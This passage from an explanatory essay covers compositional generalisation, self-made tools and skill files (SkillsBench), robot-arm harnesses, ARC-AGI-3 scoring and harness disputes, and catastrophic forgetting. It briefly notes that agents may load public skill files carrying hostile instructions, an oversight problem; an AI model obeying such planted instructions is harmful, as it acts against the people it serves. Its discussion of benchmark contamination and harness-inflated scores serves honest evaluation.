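The evidence suggests that developers need practice problems for each main type of combination, but not for all 166 million ways of choosing three skills from a thousand. The problems have to be easy enough for the model to solve some of them. General learners therefore look more promising than *OMEGA* alone would suggest. Specialised models could still be useful in fields where the important combinations are few and unlike those in other fields.

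### An experiment that could decide

A small experiment could resolve much of Yuan and colleagues' dispute with Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Researchers could take the copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B whose arithmetic training included no two-part problems, measure how often it solves them, and then start RL on those problems instead of on ones with three to five parts. If the model learned to solve two-part problems and then longer ones, the original training failed mainly because it started with problems that were too hard. If it solved some two-part problems at first but did not improve, that would be strong evidence that RL needs worked examples of combining skills to build on.

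Testing whether RL can teach a model to combine skills when pretraining has not would require controlling pretraining as well. Researchers would train models of several sizes from scratch on text that teaches every skill separately, with no combined examples for some models, a few for others and many for the rest. During RL, every model would practice each skill the same number of times, starting with pairs of skills and receiving partial credit on problems where no attempt succeeds. The final tests would use skills that the model had never combined with any other, arranged in chains, in branching tasks and in problems where one skill changes how another applies. If models with no combined examples caught up with the others on all three, they could learn to combine skills from practice alone. If they caught up only on chains, the type of combination would be the main obstacle. If they never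 caught up but larger models needed fewer combined examples, scale would reduce the need for combined training without removing it.

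## Can a system extend itself with tools, code and written instructions?

Developers can train a model to combine skills, but some methods work without changing its weights. A harness can split a hard task into steps the model can already do, and an agent can save a method that worked and reuse it. In 2026 experiments, both approaches improved results, though agents were better at building tools they could test immediately than at writing advice for later use.

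### From a gap to a stored skill

An agent that extends itself notices a gap, writes a tool or a skill file to fill it, tests the result and stores it for later tasks. Suppose the agent working in Odoo often has to look up vendors' countries. It could write a short program that takes a vendor's name and returns the country, check the program on three vendors whose addresses it can read, and save it. But if all three were American, a program that returned "United States" for every vendor would pass the check, and the agent would save it and repeat the mistake every month.

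Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, was an early example. A language model with fixed weights proposed a goal, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and wrote a program to achieve it. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any errors, and the model revised the program until a separate model call judged that the goal had been reached. The harness then stored the program in a library, where later programs could call it. Minecraft suits this loop unusually well because a failed attempt has almost no consequences and it is easy to check whether the player has a pickaxe.

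### Splitting a task into familiar pieces

A harness can also extend a model without storing anything new, by changing what each model call must process. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a recursive language model, a harness in which a main model writes programs that send pieces of a long input to fresh copies of itself.

In one test, OOLONG, a model must label a long list of short texts and answer questions about the whole list. A program that sends the list in batches to copies of the model for labelling also works on a list eight times as long. It makes more calls, but each copy still receives one short batch, and the main model's context still contains only a short program and its output.

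The researchers used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. For OOLONG, the input grew from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. The largest increase was in a retrieval test, which went from two hidden items in at most 64,000 tokens to eight in up to four million. They trained the model on its own and, in separate runs, in several harnesses. On its own, the model often scored higher on the short tasks than it did in the harnesses, but it scored poorly on the long ones. In the recursive harness, it learned more slowly, and its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. The comparison disadvantages the model on its own, though, because some of the long inputs did not fit in its normal context, which the researchers had to extend artificially.

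The other harnesses help explain the result. One let the model run programs but not call fresh copies of itself. The model did well there when code could find the answer, as in tracing connections through a graph, but struggled when it had to read and judge every item. Another, Pi, resembled an ordinary coding agent and could use subagents. In Pi, the model learned habits that work on short inputs but fail on long ones, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists itself. Access to subagents was therefore not enough, because the model also had to learn a plan that did not depend on the input's length. In the recursive harness, labelling accuracy on OOLONG was about as high in the long tests as in training, which supports the claim that each piece stayed familiar to the model.

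Some plans also carried over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to sort questions by type and tested it on spotting spam in an input about four times as long. They also trained it to match texts by writing style and tested it on matching mathematics problems. In a third pair of tasks, they trained it on opinions on Twitter and tested it on errors in language models' transcripts. The recursive harness transferred best in all three cases. This is a limited kind of compositional generalisation, because each pair of tasks called for much the same plan. The model in Sun and colleagues' ball-simulation experiments had a similar limit, as it could mix familiar features but could not find a new idea.

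The gains were smaller when the tests did not share a plan with the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues used eight harder benchmarks, including searches of large document collections and questions about expert reports, and also tested a stronger model. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
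| Recursive harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive harness, RL on tailored practice tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Recursive harness, imitation of solutions to tailored tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The harness made the weaker model worse, and RL on the short tasks only restored it to roughly its performance without the harness. The stronger model gained 15.6 points from the harness without training. About half of that gain came from one benchmark on which the model alone scored zero. The benchmark's collection has about 456 million tokens, far too many to fit in a context window. On expert documents of about 31,000 tokens, which do fit, the same model scored 58.2 alone and 53.1 in the harness. Splitting a task can lower performance, and a model that can read the whole input may do better without splitting it.

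To create the tailored practice tasks, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 sample data from each benchmark and asked it to find a program that would solve that kind of task. Claude then invented tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For some of these, prepared answers replaced the calls to fresh copies, which reduced the computation needed for practice. A version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to imitate successful solutions, called RLM-27B, scored 12.4 points more than the untrained model in the same harness and took about a third as many steps. (The paper's headline gain of 26.9 per cent is relative to the original score of 46.1.) The result is good evidence that developers can teach a model to use a harness well, but weaker evidence that a system can extend itself, because a more capable model had studied each kind of test and chosen the plan.

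Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLM-27B could combine whole solutions. They took 87 tasks that it solved 97.5 per cent of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed at least 90 per cent of the chains (0.975⁴), but it completed 55.2 per cent. By default it worked through all four tasks in one growing record. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the figure to 47.2 per cent, while training on examples of such handovers raised it to 77.5 per cent. The harness had allowed handovers from the start, but the model used them well only after this training. Similar training made the original Qwen3.8-27B worse, perhaps because it could not solve the individual tasks reliably enough for a handover to help.

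### Skill files by people and by agents

A harness that splits a task relies on what the model already knows, but a skill file can add new knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help on 87 professional tasks in fields from hydrology to network security, with a program to check each result. It compared up to three conditions, including one where the agent had only the task's instructions and another where it also had human-written skill files, which it had to notice and open by itself.

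In the remaining condition, the agent wrote its own skill files. In one session, it saw the task, was told not to solve it, and wrote files for that type of work. It then attempted the task in a new session with only those files. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Agent | Tasks passed without skill files | Change with human-written files | Change with self-written files |
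|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

These figures come from the June 2026 version of *SkillsBench*, and earlier versions give different ones. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across all 18 combinations that Li and colleagues tested with human-written files.

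The human-written files helped most in natural science, where they added 28.8 points, and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that the files help more with specialised procedures, such as processing scientific signals, because models' training data covers these less. Short, focused files worked much better than exhaustive documentation, which added only 0.7 points. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the average score. Typically the file prescribed an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked, or required a program the agent could not debug.

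The benchmark probably overstates how much an average skill file helps. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference and chose skill files from the top quarter of published ones by quality. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, add that some of the files come close to giving away the solution. For a task about counting flood days at river stations, three files together named the data service to call, gave the address of the official flood thresholds and included code for counting the days. Li and colleagues screened the files for answers to specific tasks, but a file can pass such a check and still suit one task far better than any other.

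Li and colleagues reviewed records of the attempts and found several causes for the losses from self-written files. Sometimes the solving agent never discovered the files, some files contained errors stated with confidence, and in other cases the writing session displaced work that the solving session should have done. The losses are therefore partly due to the awkward division into two sessions. A simpler reason may be that a model writing from memory can mostly offer only what the same model could already recall in the solving session, whereas a human expert can add knowledge the model lacks.

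### Finding the right file among thousands

Li and colleagues counted about two million published skill files in 2026, though the same file can appear in more than one source. An agent that wants to pick up a skill from this supply has to find the right file, recognise it and ignore the rest. (It may also load a file with hostile instructions, which is a problem for oversight.)

Liu and colleagues tested these steps on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks, using a collection of 34,198 files from public sources. When they told Claude Opus 4.6 to load the human-written files for each task, it passed 55.4 per cent of the tasks. When it could choose whether to load them, it passed 51.2 per cent, and it loaded all the relevant files in only about half of its attempts. Mixing in similar but less useful files lowered the score to 43.5 per cent. When the model had to search the whole collection, which included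 the right files, it passed 40.1 per cent. It passed 35.4 per cent with no skill files, so having to choose and search removed more than three-quarters of the files' benefit.

Imperfect search explains only part of the loss. At its best, the search put about two-thirds of the right files among its first five results, but much of the loss came before any searching, when the agent already had the files. Loading more files does not solve the problem either. Kimi K2.5 loaded files much more readily than Claude, but passed about 39 per cent of tasks whether or not the researchers told it to load them.

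The most realistic test excluded the files written for these tasks, so the agent could find only general ones. Claude passed 38.4 per cent of the tasks, three percentage points more than with no files. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored slightly lower than they had without files, apparently because they followed instructions that did not fit the task. In practice, a large library adds much to an agent's skills only if someone has already written a good file for a similar task.

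Agents can do better if they adapt the skill files they find. Liu and colleagues had an agent explore the task using the retrieved files and then rewrite them to suit it. This recovered much of the lost performance when the original files were reasonably relevant, but less when they were not. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents that comes with no skill files, searching and rewriting together raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent. Repeated revision can also improve files that an agent has written from scratch. One such method, SkillAxe, closed 47 to 67 per cent of the gap between those files and human-written ones.

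### Robot arms and self-made tools

In November 2026, the start-up Robocurve reported a large gain from tools that a model had made for itself. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI language model, scored 97 per cent at controlling a robot arm in a harness where it wrote its own tools, and 66 per cent in one that gave it a single fixed command. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, lists the lower-scoring harness, Inspect Robots, as Robocurve's own product, so the company had no obvious reason to favour the result. But two harnesses can differ in many ways, so the scores alone cannot establish that the tools made the difference.

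A second test isolated the tools better. As Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports, Robocurve took tools developed in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and added them to the original controls. They let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands without waiting for another response from the model. Astra then had to make physical robot arms stand three bottles upright, with the same allowance of model calls under both sets of controls:

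| | Original controls | With the added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the tools made no difference to success, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test also shows that the tools' benefit did not depend on the session that produced them, which is necessary if an agent is to keep an ability without changing its weights.

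It remains unclear whether it matters that the model made the tools. With the original controls, Astra had to wait for a new model response after each command. The added tools let it make several moves per response, so it could do more within a fixed allowance of calls. An engineer could have added the same feature in an afternoon. Robocurve could test whether the tools' origin matters by comparing them with a simple human-written command that accepts a list of moves. If both did equally well, the gain would come from making several moves per response. The model would still have found a useful improvement that the harness's designers had missed, but this would be little evidence of an ability to invent new skills.

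Other results confirm that a model's performance on a robot depends heavily on the interface between them. Tests by Anthropic in July 2026 found that newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects through low-level commands, but completed whole tasks at most 5.5 per cent of the time. They succeeded more often when they could call pretrained programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. A similar effect appears outside robotics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another on a test of unfamiliar games.

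Astra is still an expensive way to control a robot. Even with the added tools, it cost more than four dollars to stand up each bottle. A specialised model that runs on the robot's own computer has no charge per call, although training it costs money and it may need retraining for new work. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that the first GPT-6 Astra also had to pause for seconds to think about each movement, and quotes a researcher who considers it too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on the robot's own computer.

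The general model GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

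### Why tools helped and instructions hurt

Immediate feedback may explain why the robot tools succeeded where the self-written instructions failed. When a robot arm misses a bottle, the failure is visible within seconds and the model can change its code. The agents in *SkillsBench* were told not to solve the task while writing their instructions, so they had little chance to learn whether their advice worked.

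The results of Liu and colleagues give this explanation some support, since their agent improved its files after exploring the task. But exploration also gives a model more computing time, so the results do not fully isolate the effect of feedback.

Any of several other differences between the two cases could also explain some of the contrast. A tool runs the same way each time, whereas an agent has to find a written instruction, interpret it and decide whether it applies. The robot tools replaced unusually restrictive controls, while the *SkillsBench* agents could already run any program, which left less for a new file to add. Astra is also a newer model than the three that wrote the failed files.

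Researchers could test the feedback explanation by having one model write both tools and instructions for the same tasks. For half of the tasks, the model would first practise on similar ones and see the results. For the other half, it would get the same computing budget but no results. A fresh session would then attempt new tasks with the right tool or file already loaded, so that failing to find it could not affect the outcome. If feedback is the main cause, instructions written after practice should help, and tools written without feedback should often fail. If tools did better than instructions in both cases, the reliability of running code would matter more.

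Feedback is not enough to learn every skill. In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a project that repeatedly revised robot control code and scored it in a simulator, five of seven tasks reached a training reward of 1.0, but one that involved assembling a nut stayed near 0.06 through 87 accepted versions of the code. Laurente-Ticong describes a similar limit in a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The firm had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, and gave each model five practice runs per task to develop a method and save instructions. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 scored attempts. All nine could steer the robot through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms and never closed the fingers. This got around the models'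 weak grip, but they had not learned to grasp from practice and saved instructions.

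## Can a system master an unfamiliar task as it works?

The nine models that practised controlling a humanoid never learned to grasp laundry, but each was told its task. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the games in March 2026, when the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, mentioned above, followed in September. Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, so it could learn about a game only in context.

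### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player sees the grid and presses one of a few keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to find this out, then work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern at the top left.

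The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures that pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the controls work. Later levels get harder mainly because the player must combine earlier discoveries, so the games also test composition, with skills the player learned only minutes earlier.

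Of the 135 games, the foundation published 25 as demonstrations, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered including it only if at least two finished every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that, for each game, some people can solve it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

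The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and *a* is the number the AI system took, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. A model that takes 25 scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64 per cent, and one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops a run at five times the human median, when finishing the level would earn only about 4 per cent. It also caps the ratio *h* ÷ *a* at 1.15, so that a model that finds a two-move trick can't inflate its average. (The paper's text gives 115 per cent as the highest level score, although squaring 1.15 gives 132.)

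Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last five fifteenths. A model that finished the first three levels in 25 actions each, against a baseline of 20, would score 64 per cent on each of them. If it then got stuck, its score for the game would be (1 + 2 + 3) × 64 ÷ 15 = 25.6 per cent. However fast it was, it could not score more than 40 per cent, the weighted share of the levels it completed. The overall result is the average score across games, not the percentage of games won. A model that won every game but always took twice as many actions as people would score 25 per cent.

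### Why early models failed

All the scores below come from the semi-private games and the foundation's standard harness:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Some leading models are missing. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result.

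Some of the early failures occurred even though the model had detected the relevant rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined these findings into a plan for copying the pattern. Other attempts failed because the models mistook a game for one from their training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

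Winning a level could even hurt a model's later play. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level could be won anyway. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Coding agents did the first analysis of these records, using a written strategy for each game as a comparison, and a person checked the findings.

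### Two harnesses and two scores

In the standard harness, a model's reply on each turn includes its next action and any notes for later turns. The harness carries the reply forward but discards the private reasoning behind it. Suppose a model works out over several paragraphs of reasoning that a wall opens only when two blocks have the same colour. If the model replies only "move left", it may have to work out the rule again on the next turn.

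OpenAI objected to this design in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The company also pointed out that the harness cut off the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most about 42 grids. A model in a long game would lose its early discoveries and the reasoning that led to them.

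OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when the context fills up, instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent that Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. That comparison favours Sol because the public games are easier. Without the two settings, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones in the same harness.

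For GPT-6 Astra, the foundation ran both versions itself. It calls the second harness the Provider Adapter, because it uses memory features that the model's provider designed. ARC Prize published scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
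|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level because the model did not have to keep working out the same game. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. In the standard harness, maximum effort cost less than medium effort, probably because a model that misunderstands a game keeps paying for actions until it reaches the limit. Memory mattered more than effort for Astra, which did almost as well without extra thinking as with the most when its reasoning was preserved.

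Even the cheaper runs cost far more than human testers did. The best of them averaged about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### Which score belongs to the model

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with two changed settings and that these do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is 62.7 for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. It argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9, whereas OpenAI sells a model, though it notes that any developer can use the two settings.

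The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with one of these harnesses and 0 per cent without it. On another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. A harness can contain its designers' solution to one kind of game, so a high score with it is little evidence of what the model can learn.

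Preserving a model's reasoning does not supply a solution in this way. Chollet accepted the distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings open to all users if the tester reports both the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

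The higher score is more informative about whether a *system* can master an unfamiliar task, because human players remember their thoughts between moves and Astra can do the same in ordinary use. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and it measures a separate skill, deciding what to write down. But it can understate what a model could do with better support. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, although clearing a level earns full marks only if the model does it as efficiently as people do.

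The newest result adds little, because it is unclear which harness it should be compared with. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a gain of a tenth of a point over the first Astra's score with reasoning preserved, or more than 37 points over its score in the standard harness.

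### How Astra played

Astra turned each game into a short set of symbols and rules. In one game with extending and rotating parts, it recorded each part's length and each control's grid position, then wrote its plan as an ordered list of changes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another, it noted the turn, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models keep similar notes, but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense. Earlier models had often identified what a key did but had not turned that into a rule they could use to plan.

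With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games, because it thought the systems would need to explore much more.

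The comparison favors Astra somewhat more than it appears to, because only actions count. A model can reason at length before each action, while the human testers had more reason to save time than moves, since they were paid for each game they solved in a 90-minute session. But the baseline is also demanding, because it includes only testers who completed the level.

In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code, and it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This fits the evidence from robot arms that models make useful tools when they can test them immediately. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation does not treat these results as comparable with the human results.

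### Whether practice on similar games could explain it

A model that had practised on thousands of similar games might do well without being good at unfamiliar tasks in general. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which are grid puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation had given the model grids of numbers without mentioning the test or any colours, yet it wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that the test assigns to those numbers. Its training data must have included a lot about the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had intended this, or how much it helped.

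A company could also train a model on far more than the published puzzles. The model could invent new ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. Puzzles it saw later would then resemble ones it had already practised, even if nobody had leaked the private set.

ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder. The private games share few rules with the public ones, and the designers checked that each game was new. In one check, they tried to write a single program that solved two games. If it was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. But all the games share the same grid, few controls and progression through levels. A program can also easily detect a win, so lookalike games are well suited to RL. OpenAI says in a footnote that the two harness settings do not target the benchmark,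 but the footnote does not cover Astra's training.

Practice of this kind could have taught Astra how to explore a new game, for example by trying each key once and expecting the next level to add something new, but not the rules of a game it had never seen. Astra would then have learned each private game as it played, but the result would be weaker evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar accounting program. Practice probably doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games without any new training.

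Astra's other results give a rough idea of how widely the improvement spread. In the same harness, its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7 to 72.6 per cent. On a broad index of abilities from Artificial Analysis, the score rose from 60.9 to 61.2. This pattern would be expected if Astra had become much better at games of this kind and only slightly better elsewhere. But it doesn't prove that, because most tests in such an index reward knowledge and familiar skills, which could stay the same while the ability to learn new tasks improved.

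### Learning from a text

People also master new tasks by reading about them. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether AI models could do the same with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. They gave the models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked for new translations. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its context, did about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

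Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that the examples accounted for almost all of the improvement. The models were apparently imitating translations that resembled the new sentence, rather than learning the language from its rules as they had seemed to. Imitation is a useful way to learn, but it fails where a rule matters and no example shows it.

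CL-bench tests whether models can apply new knowledge and rules from a text. Each task supplies material that is unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as an invented set of laws, and includes questions that require it. When the benchmark was released in early 2026, the best model solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Astra is newer than the models tested and may do much better.

Astra's success with games does not guarantee that it would also learn well from a text. A player who has misunderstood a rule soon sees a move fail and can correct the mistake, as Astra did by checking its predictions, but a reader who misapplies an invented law gets no such signal. Agents that wrote skill files without attempting the task also lacked this feedback, and those files lowered their scores.

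### Where the games differ from work

The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn the rules of a short, closed task as it works, and then use them efficiently. That counts against the broadest form of the claim that models cannot learn after release. It is less of a problem for Patel, because he is concerned with learning over six months, and the median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes.

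The games also give clearer feedback than most work does. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can settle a rule. An editor who changes a video's style and then gains viewers can't be sure that the change was the cause. Every game also has a goal that the player can discover, and the harness shows which level the player is on, so the player can tell when it has succeeded. The agent that reconciled the law firm's ledgers had no such signal, and took a zero balance to mean that it had finished.

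ARC Prize describes the benchmark's scope as tightly bounded and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Mistakes in the games do little harm beyond using up actions, and players can restart a level. In contrast, an agent that learned a payroll system by trying each button could pay the staff twice. Each game also has its own rules, so a player that forgot one game completely before starting the next would lose very little.

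## Can a system keep what it has learned?

A bookkeeper who forgot each month's work would lose a great deal, because the clients, the software and the usual mistakes stay the same, unlike the games a player moves between in ARC-AGI-3. Developers can train what an agent learns into the model's weights or have the agent keep records outside them. In several 2026 experiments, agents with records did later tasks better or faster than the same agents without records, but they missed much of the possible improvement.

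### Why learning one task can erase another

Suppose a tiny neural network estimates how many minutes a batch of paperwork will take. It has two weights, one for the number of invoices and one for the number of receipts, and both start at zero. In the first task, every batch contains one invoice and one receipt and takes 10 minutes. Training raises both weights to 5, which makes the estimate correct.

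In the second task, every batch is a single invoice that takes 8 minutes. Training raises the invoice weight from 5 to 8 but leaves the receipt weight at 5, because no batch contains a receipt. The network now gets the second task right, but its estimate for the first task is now 8 + 5 = 13 minutes.

The network could have solved both tasks with weights of 8 and 2. It forgot the first task because the new examples contained no information about it. A language model spreads each ability over many weights that also serve other abilities, so training on one new subject can damage many old ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, traces the discovery of this problem to 1989. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models forget more.

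A developer can limit the damage by penalising changes to the weights. If training minimises the squared error on the new task plus the squared change in each weight, the invoice weight stops halfway, at 6.5. The network then estimates 6.5 minutes for the second task and 11.5 for the first, so both estimates are wrong by 1.5 minutes. A stronger penalty would reduce the error on the old task but increase it on the new one. Researchers call this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma.

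### Remedies that change the weights

IBM describes a more selective penalty, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017), which slows changes only to weights that earlier tasks depend on. It works best when different tasks depend on different weights. In the paperwork example, the first task depends on both weights, so the penalty would still hinder learning the second task.

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. If the network trained on both kinds of batch together, its weights would settle at 8 and 2. But the developer has to keep the old data, or have the model regenerate something like it, and pay to train on it again. A large language model might have to retrain on a great deal of old material just to learn one company's procedures.

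A developer can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. The paperwork network could keep its two weights at 5 and use an extra weight of 3 only for single invoices. Low-rank adaptation works similarly, and Transformer compares the size of one such addition to a short iPhone video. But something has to choose the right addition for each task, and the number of additions grows. *UniMem* (2026) tries to solve both problems. It stores new or rare tasks as examples, moves only recurring ones into added weights, and uses a learned component to choose between them. Across three models, it scored an average of 4 points higher than the alternatives.

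Long training can also cause the opposite problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 and proposed continual backpropagation as a remedy. Their algorithm regularly gives fresh random weights to a few of the network's units that contribute least. This keeps the network able to learn, but it does not protect old skills, and it could reset a unit that matters only for a task that rarely comes up.

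Test-time training updates a system's weights while people are using it. For example, a model given a long manual might train briefly on predicting the manual's next words before it answers questions. This counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the change. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and updates the weights of a small memory module when the input is surprising. Keeping updates for individual users would require storing a separate set of changed weights for each of them.

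SEAL, a method from 2025, has a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and the system trains a copy of the model on that text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model if the copy gets better at answering questions about the passage without seeing it. In the developers' tests, SEAL helped the model acquire new knowledge, but performance on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated.

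In Google's Nested Learning (2025), different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones capture stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Google says its prototype, Hope, did better than a standard language-model design on language and common-sense tests, and better than some rival designs at finding facts in long texts. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks the approach could reduce interference with earlier learning, but says Google's results do not solve forgetting.

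### Notes can interfere too

Most agents keep their lessons as text or code outside the model, so a new lesson need not overwrite an old one. An early example, *CLIN* (2023), kept notes on its attempts at simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. Its notes from earlier tasks raised its initial performance on new tasks by 13 points, and updating the notes as it worked added another 7.

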